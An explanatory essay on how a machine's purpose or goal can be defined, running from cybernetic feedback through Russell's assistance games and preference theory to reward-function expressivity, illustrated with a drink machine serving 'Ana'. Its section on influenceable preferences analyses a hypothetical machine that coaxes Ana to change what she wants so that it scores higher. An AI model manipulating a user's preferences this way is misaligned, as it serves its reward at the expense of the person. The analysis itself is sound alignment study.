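# What it means for a machine to have a purpose, and why no formal definition is agreed

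## The question and the concepts it needs

A machine's purpose, or goal, is what its activity is for or directed at. For most of history, nobody needed a stricter definition. A mill, for example, grinds corn because a miller wants flour. The question became harder once engineers built machines that choose among actions and learn from the results. Many researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now want machines whose purpose is to satisfy a person's preferences, whatever those turn out to be. There is no agreed mathematical account of what the preferences are, how a formal goal inside a machine refers to them, or when a machine has that goal rather than merely behaving as if it did.

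Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised the practical worry before most of the field existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt under a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games could likewise win on points at the cost of the country's survival, if the rules for victory differ from what the country wants. Wiener compared such machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", on which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded that people who start a machine too fast for them to interrupt had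 better make sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

In his warning, Wiener assumes that a machine can contain a purpose and that someone could compare that purpose with what people desire. He had some grounds for assuming this, because he had helped write a definition of purpose seventeen years earlier.

### Purpose as the correction of error

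Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the definition to the war, when Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. According to Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, the predictor never worked very well, but it showed its designers how much self-regulating machines depend on feedback. They generalised from this with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. They considered only an object's inputs and outputs, not its inner structure. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful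 by this definition, but a clock is not, because it moves toward no final condition, nor is a gun, because anyone can fire it at random.

This account depends on negative feedback, in which the object's present distance from the goal controls what it does next. A thermostat is the simplest case, though the 1943 paper does not mention it. Let g be the temperature on the dial, x the temperature of the room, and e = g − x the error. Suppose the system heats or cools the room each minute by k times the error. The next error is then (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, a room four degrees too cold is two degrees too cold a minute later, then one, then half a degree. With k = 2.5, the system overcorrects, and the room goes from four degrees too cold to six too warm to nine too cold. Rosenblueth and colleagues described the same failure in a light-seeking machine that swings ever more widely about a moving lamp.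 They compared it to the tremor of patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands shake harder as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. A homing missile applies the same rule to the angle between its heading and the line to the target, turning to reduce it.

This definition has three advantages. It does not require a future event to cause a present one, it covers both animals and machines, and it allows for failure, since a torpedo that misses a ship was still correcting its course toward it.

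The 1943 wording also admits too much. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that it counts a static object as "behaving" if other things move around it. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a dissertation on the history of these ideas, describes his better-known cases, a roulette wheel with a weight added and a clock that breaks down at midnight on the first of January. Each reaches a definite correlation with something else and so, on this wording, acquires a purpose. Rosenblueth and Wiener partly conceded the point in another 1950 paper, where they widened their classification to include weighted roulettes and compasses as passive but purposeful. Requiring feedback would at least exclude the broken clock, which corrects nothing. The compass is harder to exclude, because its needle swings back when pushed away from north, much as a room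 with a thermostat returns to its set temperature.

The definition also leaves open whose purpose a machine's goal reflects. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a book chapter on the history of feedback control, describes the float valve in a toilet tank. Low water opens the valve, the rising float shuts it, and the householder changes the level by moving the float along its link to the valve. Someone observing only the inputs and outputs could identify the goal, a certain water level, but not that the level matters to the people in the house. In old philosophical terms, Nahas calls an artefact's purpose extrinsic, given by a maker or user, and an organism's intrinsic. The 1943 definition cannot make this distinction, although the paper that proposed it described its self-correcting machines as intrinsically purposeful. The philosopher Hans Jonas complained that the paper confused serving a purpose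 with carrying one out.

Rosenblueth and Wiener did not think they needed to draw the distinction. They held that a purpose has to be recognisable from the act, without speculation about the structure of whatever is acting. In a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, they imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or a set of mechanical controls is driving. It probably makes none to somebody who has to predict what the car will do, but it matters a great deal to somebody who has to decide whom to blame, or which part to change so that the car stops chasing people.

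Stafford Beer, a British management consultant and cybernetician, took the behavioural approach further. His maxim in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979) is that the purpose of a system is what it does, and he saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. The maxim is a useful corrective to managers who describe an organisation by its good intentions. But the feedback account allowed a system to fail at its purpose, and the maxim, taken as a definition, does not. A torpedo that always misses would have the purpose of missing, and Wiener's bottle factory would have the purpose of ruining its owner. Beer recognised such implications, and concluded that the purpose of the railway near his home in west Wales was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He also granted that observers impute purposes to systems. Wiener's warning, however, concerns the gap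 between what people want from a machine and what it does, so an engineer who adopts the maxim as a definition needs another word for what people want.

### Intended purpose, training objective, attributed goal

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for separate things. An *intended purpose* is what a designer or user wants the machine to bring about. A *training objective* is the formal quantity, such as a score or an error, that training pushes the machine to increase or decrease. An *attributed goal* is one that an observer ascribes to the machine based on its behaviour, internal workings or history. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, is one way to ascribe such a goal.

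A machine's intended purpose, training objective and attributed goal can differ even when the machine is quite simple. Wiener described checkers programs that rated each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, such as pieces gained and mobility. From time to time such a program stopped playing and searched the record of past games for the weights that corresponded best to winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Its intended purpose was to play good checkers, and its training objective was the fit between the weights and the results of past games. In the middle of a game, an opponent would naturally have said that its goal was to win. Near the end, the program kept to its mid-game strategy of direct attack when the emptier board called for manoeuvre, and it was clumsy at finishing off a beaten player, so someone who watched only endgames could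 fairly have concluded that its goal was to take pieces. The attributed goal depended on which situations the observer had seen, even though the program was the same throughout.

Wiener also argued that with programming of this kind, designers no longer effectively understand how the machine reaches its conclusions. They may then know what they intended, and even what they trained the machine to do, without knowing what kind of machine they have built.

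### A purpose that belongs to someone else

In what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls the standard model of AI, people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, judged the model a mistake, because outside artificial settings such as board games people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) offers three principles in its place:

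1. The machine has one objective, which is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

Russell defines behaviour broadly to include inaction, requests, commands, permissions, artefacts and social structures. He and his colleagues expressed the principles mathematically as assistance games, in which a person and a machine share the person's reward function but only the person knows it.

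The principles give a machine a different kind of target from the one in the 1943 account. Rosenblueth and colleagues held that a purposeful object needs signals from its goal; a torpedo, for example, can detect a ship. Preferences, as Russell remarks, are in people and not in the machines, so no sensor can detect them directly. The machine can only observe what people do and infer from that the preferences it is supposed to serve.

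Ana has a machine in her kitchen that makes her morning drink. An engineer says, "This machine's purpose is to satisfy Ana's preferences." To give that sentence a definite meaning, someone has to define three parts of it.

One part is *what Ana's preferences are*. Russell's technical phrase is preferences among lotteries over complete futures, which means a ranking of gambles whose outcomes are entire courses the world might take. Ana has never considered such a gamble, but she has opinions about coffee, and she has habits, some of which she would like to break.

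Another is *what ties the machine's goal to those preferences*. Suppose the machine computes a number and acts to raise it, and the engineer has labelled the number "Ana's satisfaction". Something other than the label has to make the number about Ana, rather than about the button she presses after each cup or whoever happens to be in the kitchen.

The remaining part is *what makes the goal the machine's own*. An engineer who knew Ana well could write a fixed timetable of drinks that pleased her every day. The machine would satisfy her preferences, but one might still hold that the purpose was the engineer's and that the machine only served it, like the float valve. Whether that matters depends on what happens when circumstances change. For example, if Ana's doctor told her to stop drinking coffee, a machine following the timetable would keep making it.

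An engineer could get any one of these right and the others wrong. For example, a perfect theory of Ana's preferences doesn't help if the number in the machine tracks the button instead of those preferences.

### The formal vocabulary

Most attempts to supply the missing definitions start from the same small stock of mathematics. The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*, a model of a world in which something acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule for how the world moves on:

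P(s′ | s, a) = the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state s and the action a.

"Markov" means that the present state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what comes next. In the kitchen, the state might record whether there are beans in the jar. Brewing coffee with the last beans leads to a state in which the jar is empty.

A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. If Ana takes coffee four times out of five when there are beans, then π(coffee | beans) = 0.8. A policy describes how someone behaves but doesn't explain why.

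A *reward function*, R(s, a), gives a number to each step of behaviour. Since actions have later consequences, what counts is the total over time, and *discounting* gives less weight to rewards the later they come:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.9, a good cup tomorrow is worth nine tenths as much as the same cup today, and a reward of 1 every morning forever adds up to 10 instead of infinity.

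A *utility function*, U, gives numbers to whole outcomes or histories, so that higher numbers mean more preferred. When an action a can lead to several outcomes o, its value is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o).

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard justification in 1944, which Russell summarises as follows: anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be viewed as maximising expected utility. One condition is transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. A discounted sum of rewards is one kind of utility function over histories, but it is easy to write down other kinds. For example, if Ana enjoys tea mainly because she has had coffee three days running, her enjoyment depends on the sequence of drinks, and a reward based only on this morning's cup will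 miss it.

Real people do not choose their best option every time, so a model of choice needs some slack. The commonest device is *Boltzmann-rational* choice, in which a person picks better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b)), where the sum runs over all the options b.

V(a) is the value of option a, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how strongly choice depends on value. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of choosing the best one approaches 1.

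### Ana's ten mornings

On ten mornings with both drinks on offer, Ana takes coffee eight times and tea twice. Assume that today's choice changes nothing about tomorrow. Each morning is then a decision of a single step, discounting drops out, and the value of a drink is simply its reward. Assume too that eight in ten is her long-run rate and not an accident of a short record. Dividing the Boltzmann probability of coffee by that of tea cancels the sum underneath and leaves

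P(coffee) / P(tea) = exp(β[R(coffee) − R(tea)]).

The left side is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Taking logarithms shows that β times the reward gap equals ln 4, so with β = 1 the gap is about 1.39.

The calculation determines only the difference between the two rewards, so 1.39 for coffee and 0 for tea predict the same choices as 101.39 and 100. It also assumes that β = 1, and the ten mornings provide no evidence for that value. A machine that takes these rewards as its goal and pours whichever drink has the higher reward will pour coffee on all ten mornings, although Ana would have taken tea on two of them. The formula treats those two choices as noise, whether they were mistakes or exactly what she wanted.

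## Deciding what counts as a person's preferences

After the ten mornings, Ana tells her machine that she wants to give up coffee. The next morning she presses the button for coffee. The machine now has a record of choices that favours coffee by four to one, and her statement that she wants to give it up. An engineer who wants the machine to satisfy Ana's preferences has to decide which of these, if either, counts as her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing against another. Theorists disagree about where to find that ranking, and so about what would make the machine's estimate of it wrong, which has to be settled before anyone can check the estimate.

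### What she chooses and what she says

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choice, with no reference to mental states, an approach economists call revealed preference. In its simplest version, one option is at least as good as another for Ana if she ever picks it when the other is available. She has picked coffee over tea and tea over coffee, so this definition counts her as indifferent between them. To recover a preference for coffee, the engineer has to add a model of noise in her choices, such as the Boltzmann formula.

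With the noise model added, the machine is wrong about Ana only if it mispredicts what she will pick. If it predicts that she will choose coffee eight times in ten and she does, its estimate counts as correct even if she wants to stop. This makes the account easy to test. Some economists still hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns of choice, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most never followed Samuelson in adopting this view.

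The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that a choice doesn't show its motive. Suppose a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl because taking it would be rude. If the bowl had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices seem to show that she prefers nothing to an apple and also an apple to nothing, but they make sense to anyone who knows she is polite. Ana's eight coffees are likewise compatible with enjoying coffee, dreading the headache she gets without it, or humouring a flatmate who likes to share a pot. According to *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Sen also argued that talk of "revealing" a preference presupposes something in the mind to reveal. In *Revealed Preferences with Plural Motives*, Silva-Leander and Seth (2017) extended Samuelson's model to people who act on both self-interested and moral motives. This required assumptions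 about those motives, because nobody can observe them.

In "Rational Fools" (1977), quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen complains that economists expect a single ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual behaviour. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked. It cannot for someone like Ana, who enjoys coffee, sleeps badly because of it, thinks she ought to stop, and still drinks it.

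Ana's statement that she wants to quit coffee looks like better evidence than her drinking it, since the statement is about what she wants. An engineer can treat it as one more piece of behaviour, and then has to decide how much weight to give it against the eight cups she drinks. Or the engineer can treat it as a report on her own mind, in which case an estimate of her preferences is wrong if it contradicts what she sincerely reports. She can also report preferences that her choices could never reveal, such as which prize she would like to win in a lottery. But she may say she wants to quit because her doctor is in the room. Her answer may also depend on the time of day, if she rejects coffee at ten in the evening and asks for it at seven in the morning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the point that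 people's stated preferences about an experience can vary with when they are asked.

### What she would want if she knew more

Many theorists therefore correct a person's preferences before counting them. One kind of correction, known as laundering, drops some preferences, such as malicious ones. Another replaces a person's actual preferences with those she would have under better conditions. The economist John Harsanyi did both. He counted what people would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, and he left out wants that came from envy or sadism.

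The philosopher Peter Railton changed the question from what a fully informed, level-headed Ana would want for herself to what she would want the actual Ana, who has cravings, to want. The fully informed Ana might have no trouble stopping at one cup, and so might want coffee for herself, but she could well advise the actual Ana to avoid coffee altogether.

On these accounts, the machine's estimate is wrong if the informed Ana would rank the drinks differently, or would advise a different ranking. Suppose Ana wants to quit coffee only because she read an article that misreported a medical trial. If she were informed, she might still prefer coffee, in which case a machine that keeps pouring it has her preferences right even while she protests. But the informed Ana is hypothetical, so nobody can observe what she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there seems to be no easy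 way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from her actual ones and her circumstances.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, took the correction furthest. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A doesn't help him, since he would have asked for box B had he known. Yudkowsky calls what Fred would choose after such corrections his volition. He then extends the corrections beyond single facts, to what Fred would choose if he thought faster and had grown into the person he wishes he were. Coherent extrapolated volition means doing this for all of humanity and acting where the extrapolated wishes agree. A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, includes better self-control among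 the conditions. That seems to favour Ana's evening wish, if only weakness of will keeps her drinking coffee.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that his proposal leaves much open. The procedure takes in facts about Fred's brain and the world, does "something complicated", and returns his volition. One could give the same name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and reads the waving of its leaves. Yudkowsky also described ways extrapolation can fail to give a usable answer. The outcome may be unpredictable, which he called spread. For example, Ana might become a contented tea or coffee drinker, depending on whom she meets next year. Or the wish may contradict itself, which he called muddle, as when Ana wants coffee every morning she goes without it and regrets it every morning she drinks it. In such cases there is no single answer for the machine to estimate. If an early system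 met too much spread or muddle, Yudkowsky wanted it to stop guessing and leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down.

### Options she cannot rank

Each of these accounts is supposed to give the machine a ranking, and engineers generally want the ranking in numbers. One of the axioms that make this possible is *completeness*, the assumption that for any two options X and Y, the person ranks X at least as high as Y, or Y at least as high as X. Completeness allows indifference, where both are true, but rules out a *preferential gap*, where neither is true.

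The small-improvement argument is a reason to think that people have such gaps in their preferences. Suppose Ana compares quitting coffee with keeping her morning cup, and doesn't prefer either one to the other. Then the shop takes a penny off each bag of beans. She would rather keep coffee with the discount than without it, but she still doesn't prefer it to quitting. If she had ranked the two options as exactly equal, the penny would have made her prefer keeping coffee. So she ranks neither option higher, and she doesn't rank them as equal either.

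No utility function can reproduce this pattern. If she prefers neither option, the function must set U(keep) = U(quit). Since she likes the discount, U(keep + penny) > U(keep), so U(keep + penny) > U(quit). But Ana doesn't prefer keeping with the discount to quitting. The argument works only if she notices the improvement. If she can't taste one extra grain of sugar in her cup, the engineer can't infer a gap in her preferences from the fact that the grain doesn't change her mind.

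Philosophers disagree about how to interpret these cases. Joseph Raz took them as evidence that some options are incomparable, which means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains, that no positive value relation holds between them. Boot defends Raz's reading. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, holds that such options are on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Others think the comparison is merely vague. On all three readings, a machine that stores one exact number for each option records something more definite than the facts support.

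The reason Ana has no ranking matters to the engineer. She may not have thought about it, and reflection would lead her to one answer, which a machine could try to predict. Reflection might instead lead her to any of several answers, leaving nothing to predict until she makes up her mind. Or the options may differ in ways that she can never compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

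The best-known argument for coherent preferences is that incoherent ones cost a person money. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A. A dealer swaps her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now has the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. This *money pump* is an argument against circular preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson and others have tried to build one against gaps in preferences, which Thornley (2023) sets out step by step in *There are no coherence theorems*. Suppose Ana starts with discounted coffee. She doesn't prefer it to quitting, so she may quit. She doesn't prefer quitting to full-price coffee, so she may then start buying coffee again at full price. She would then have something she likes less than what she started with, even though she knew in advance which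 choices she would face.

Thornley replies that nothing in her preferences forces her to make both moves. She can follow the rule of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, once she has given up the discounted coffee, she doesn't go back to coffee at full price. Thornley shows that the rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices.

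A critic may answer that someone who always stays off coffee at that point behaves exactly like someone who prefers quitting to full-price coffee, so the rule has in effect filled the gap. But if they face the same choice without having turned anything down, someone with the preference will quit, while someone with only the rule may do either. The dispute therefore depends on whether it can be rational to let past offers affect a present choice. Gustafsson's argument requires that it can't be, but Ana's vulnerability to the pump can't be the reason, because the rule protects her from it.

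Even a successful money pump would only show that gaps in her preferences cost Ana money, not that a machine is entitled to fill them for her. If the machine treats a gap as a slight preference for quitting and acts on it every day, it will push her towards a result she has never favoured. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give this as one reason to build machines that can represent incomplete preferences.

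### Preferences the machine can change

A machine that talks to Ana every morning may also change what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds to the Markov decision process a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can change. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ. Sometimes one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, and the machine can follow it. Otherwise somebody has to choose which of those reward functions to judge policies by.

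One of their examples is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. He would hate this beforehand and welcome it afterwards. The same thing can happen in the kitchen with Ana's caffeine habit. "Resolved" Ana wants to quit, and "contented" Ana is happy with her habit. Each morning the machine can leave her alone or coax her with a fresh cup and soothing words about caffeine. If it coaxes her, she is contented the next morning, and if it leaves her alone, she is resolved. Resolved Ana scores a morning of coaxing at −100, and contented Ana scores it at +100. Both score being left alone at 0. Ana starts out resolved, and the machine plans for ten mornings without discounting.

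If Ana's feelings on each morning decide that morning's score, coaxing her every day earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. Leaving her alone earns nothing, so the machine coaxes. Carroll and colleagues compare this rule with seven others:

| Whose judgement counts | What the machine does to Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ana as she is each morning (real-time reward) | Coaxes her daily, for a total of 800 | Rewards making her easier to please |
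| Ana as she is at the end (final reward) | Coaxes her daily, for a total of 1,000 | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Ana as she was at the start (initial reward) | Leaves her alone, but would coax her every day if she had started out contented | Locks in whatever she wanted first |
| Ana as she would have become without the machine (natural shifts) | Leaves her alone | Gives up on helping her to do better than that |
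| Ana as she is each morning, with the machine barred from changing how her attitudes develop (constrained real-time reward) | Leaves her alone | May forbid almost any action |
| Ana as she is this morning, ignoring all later ones (myopic reward) | Leaves her alone while she is resolved | Overlooks delayed harm |
| One version of Ana that the designer considers correct (privileged reward) | Depends on the version | The designer has to make the choice |
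| Every version of Ana she could become, each with a veto (ParetoUD) | Leaves her alone | Often permits only inaction |

This example favors the cautious rules, because leaving Ana alone happens to be a good result. Suppose instead that her resolution would fade within a week, and that the machine could sustain it with a reminder each evening. The constrained rule forbids the reminders because they change how her attitudes develop. ParetoUD permits a policy only if every version of Ana likes it at least as much as inaction, so it also forbids the reminders if contented Ana finds them a nuisance. Under the natural-shifts rule, the machine soon defers to the contented Ana she would have become, and serves coffee. These rules prevent the machine from talking Ana out of her resolution, but also from helping her keep it.

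A less obvious problem with judging everything by a person's initial wishes is that the person may change their mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant motivates him to become one. He dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it considers only his initial ambition.

Changing how far ahead the machine plans doesn't solve the problem either. If it plans for only two mornings, coaxing Ana scores −100 + 100 = 0, no better than leaving her alone. If it plans for three or more, coaxing scores higher. Planning only a short way ahead causes a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. Clickbait attracts attention immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will keep choosing it.

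They also observe that the mathematics would stay the same if the coffee were replaced with physiotherapy exercises that Ana resents at first but is later glad she did. Many people would then call the coaxing good care, so an engineer can't distinguish manipulation from help using the formal model alone.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Carroll and colleagues remark that people can help a friend whose wants change, even without a theory of which self counts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want machines to have the same ability. They argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons. A machine told only that Ana ranks tea above coffee cannot predict what she would think of decaffeinated coffee, but it can make a good guess if it is told that she wants to sleep better. And when preferences are incomplete, or change with time and context, "satisfy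 Ana's preferences" does not specify a single course of action.

They propose that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what Ana wants, or pretend to know the answer when she finds a choice hard. It gives her values some priority over her immediate requests, lets those values change in acceptable ways, and respects other people. At seven in the morning it might remind her of what she said the night before, offer her decaf, and make the coffee if she insisted.

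That behaviour is sensible, more so than anything in the table. But the proposal relies on words such as "good" and "acceptable", which have no formal definition either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect society to decide what these words mean. They also grant that the assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. In their account, preferences are part of the evidence rather than the target, so the engineer still needs to know what they are.

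Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, has a more specific objection to Russell's assistance games. The machine in such a game can be uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one at all. It divides its belief among candidate utility functions, and evidence only shifts belief from one candidate to another. If Ana's preferences have gaps, every candidate is wrong, but the machine cannot learn this from any amount of evidence because it gave the possibility no probability at the start.

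One repair is to let a candidate be a set of utility functions, with Ana preferring one option to another only where every function in the set agrees. Some of the functions would rank quitting above discounted coffee and some below, which reproduces the gap in her preferences. Spizzirri replies to repairs of this kind that the machine must still act, so it has to weigh the options in secret, pick arbitrarily, or ask the person every time, which is impractical on a large scale. This is a smaller problem for a drinks machine, which can ask, than for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. An arbitrary pick between options that Ana doesn't rank goes against none of her preferences, but such picks become a failure when they together lead in a direction that she would have wanted a say in.

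Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, would object even if Ana's preferences were complete, stable and well informed, because satisfying them is not the same as doing what there is good reason to do. If she wanted the machine to sort coffee beans by size all day, it could satisfy her perfectly and achieve nothing worthwhile. They credit Russell with making machines reason about what people want, but they think a machine should also be able to judge whether those ends are good.

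Defenders of preferences can accept that people sometimes want worthless things. They object that every alternative lets somebody other than Ana decide what is good for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that paternalism will be hard to avoid if other people select which of her preferences matter. If a machine judges ends, that power goes to the machine or to whoever trained it. Yudkowsky held that among people, once a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are too fond of running each other's lives. He did not extend the rule to very powerful machines. He thought that a genie that explains why a wish is deadly and then grants it anyway has not helped anybody.

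This defence works well against an engineer who would withhold coffee from Ana because of a theory about her welfare, but it is weaker where her surroundings have shaped what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recall the argument of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, so deferring to those preferences can mean deferring to whatever limited their options. The defence also doesn't help the engineer choose between Ana's evening and morning preferences. At ten she can tell the machine to ignore whatever she asks for at seven, and at seven she can tell it to ignore what she said at ten. Both instructions come from Ana, so a rule of deferring to her doesn't settle which one the machine should follow.

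## Writing the goal down

Suppose Ana settles the conflict herself by deciding that her evening wishes count. She works out how she ranks every course the next few weeks could take and tells the engineer, who must then write the ranking in a form the machine can apply to its options. The engineer could use a utility function over whole histories, a reward for each step, a logical formula or a page of ordinary prose. These forms differ in what they can express, and some goals that take one sentence of English cannot be expressed as a reward.

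### From preferences to a reward

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved exactly when a utility function can represent someone's preferences. Their theorem concerns preferences among lotteries, or gambles, and has four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Ana's preferences have no gaps.
- *Transitivity.* Her preferences carry over along a chain, which rules out circles like the stamp collector's.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries A and B with the same chance of some third lottery C leaves their order unchanged. If she prefers coffee to tea, she also prefers a coin toss between coffee and water to a coin toss between tea and water.
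- *Continuity.* If she ranks A above B and B above C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

Ana's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function U such that she ranks A at least as high as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high. The zero point and the unit of U are arbitrary, but nothing else is. If we set U(water) = 0 and U(coffee) = 1, and Ana is indifferent between tea and a gamble with a 70% chance of coffee and a 30% chance of water, then U(tea) = 0.7.

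She cannot compare quitting coffee with keeping it, which already breaks the first axiom. This is also a problem for reward functions, because, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, they can encode only goals that make every pair of options comparable.

Even with complete preferences, a utility function over histories is unwieldy. A choice between two drinks on each of ten mornings already produces 1,024 possible histories. Engineers in reinforcement learning, where machines learn by trial and error to collect reward, therefore prefer to score each step and add up the scores. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed in his *reward hypothesis* that any goal or purpose can be understood this way, as maximizing, on average, the sum of a single number that the machine receives at each step.

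Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what would have to be true of a goal for Sutton to be right about it. They treat a goal as a preference among lotteries over finite histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The four axioms then guarantee a reward of a sort, since the engineer can define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened since the beginning. To get a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any step t and any lotteries A and B,

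U(t, then A) − U(t, then B) = γ(t) [U(A) − U(B)], with γ(t) between 0 and 1.

Putting the same step in front of two futures may weaken Ana's preference between them, but it may not reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for each step such that

U(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)U(h)

for every history h. This is the discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step. They have also formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

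The fifth axiom is easy to violate. Suppose Ana prefers coffee to tea on any single morning, but prefers tea after a morning of coffee. Adding a morning of coffee before both options reverses her preference, which would require a negative γ. A reward based on both today's cup and yesterday's might still fit her preferences.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for goals that satisfy the axioms and fails for others. They answer the objection that real people violate the axioms by distinguishing how someone expresses a goal from how they behave in pursuing it. This distinction accounts for slips and bad reasoning, but not for Ana's gap, which is in the preferences she would express.

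### A rule that no reward captures

Suppose mixing coffee and tea upsets Ana's stomach. She has one cup in the morning and one in the afternoon, and she doesn't mind which drink she gets as long as both cups are the same. Her world has two states, morning and afternoon, which alternate whatever the machine pours. The machine has four fixed policies: coffee both times (CC), tea both times (TT), coffee then tea (CT), and tea then coffee (TC). The engineer wants a reward that makes CC and TT optimal and the mixed policies worse.

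Let m(C) and m(T) be the rewards for coffee and tea in the morning, and a(C) and a(T) the rewards in the afternoon. Over one day the policies are worth

V(CC) = m(C) + γa(C)  
V(TT) = m(T) + γa(T)  
V(CT) = m(C) + γa(T)  
V(TC) = m(T) + γa(C).

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so V(CC) + V(TT) = V(CT) + V(TC). Suppose CC and TT are both optimal, each worth V*. The values of the two mixed policies must then add up to 2V*. Neither can exceed V*, because V* is the maximum, so each equals V* and both mixed policies are optimal too. Repeating the day forever multiplies all four values by the same factor, so the result still holds.

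An engineer who tries anyway might choose m(C) = 3, m(T) = 1, a(C) = 0 and a(T) = 2. Without discounting, CC and TT are both worth 3, as intended, but CT is worth 5, so the machine pours coffee and then tea, and Ana gets a stomach ache. Requiring only that CC and TT each be worth more than CT and TC doesn't help, because the values of CC and TT always add up to the same total as those of CT and TC.

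Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this kind of limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. Their main example reverses Ana's rule by requiring the machine to take a different action in each state, and they show that no choice of discount or transitions between states lets a reward express it. They also give an efficient linear-programming procedure that takes a small world and a set of acceptable policies and either returns a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. When they ran it on random sets of policies in worlds with a handful of states, some sets were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies grew less alike.

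How much this matters depends on whether the engineer may change the states. Ana's rule violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, because the morning's drink decides which drink is better in the afternoon. The engineer can split the afternoon into two states, "afternoon after coffee" and "afternoon after tea", and reward the matching drink in each. But the engineer has to know in advance which facts about the past the goal depends on, and each added fact multiplies the number of states the machine has to learn about.

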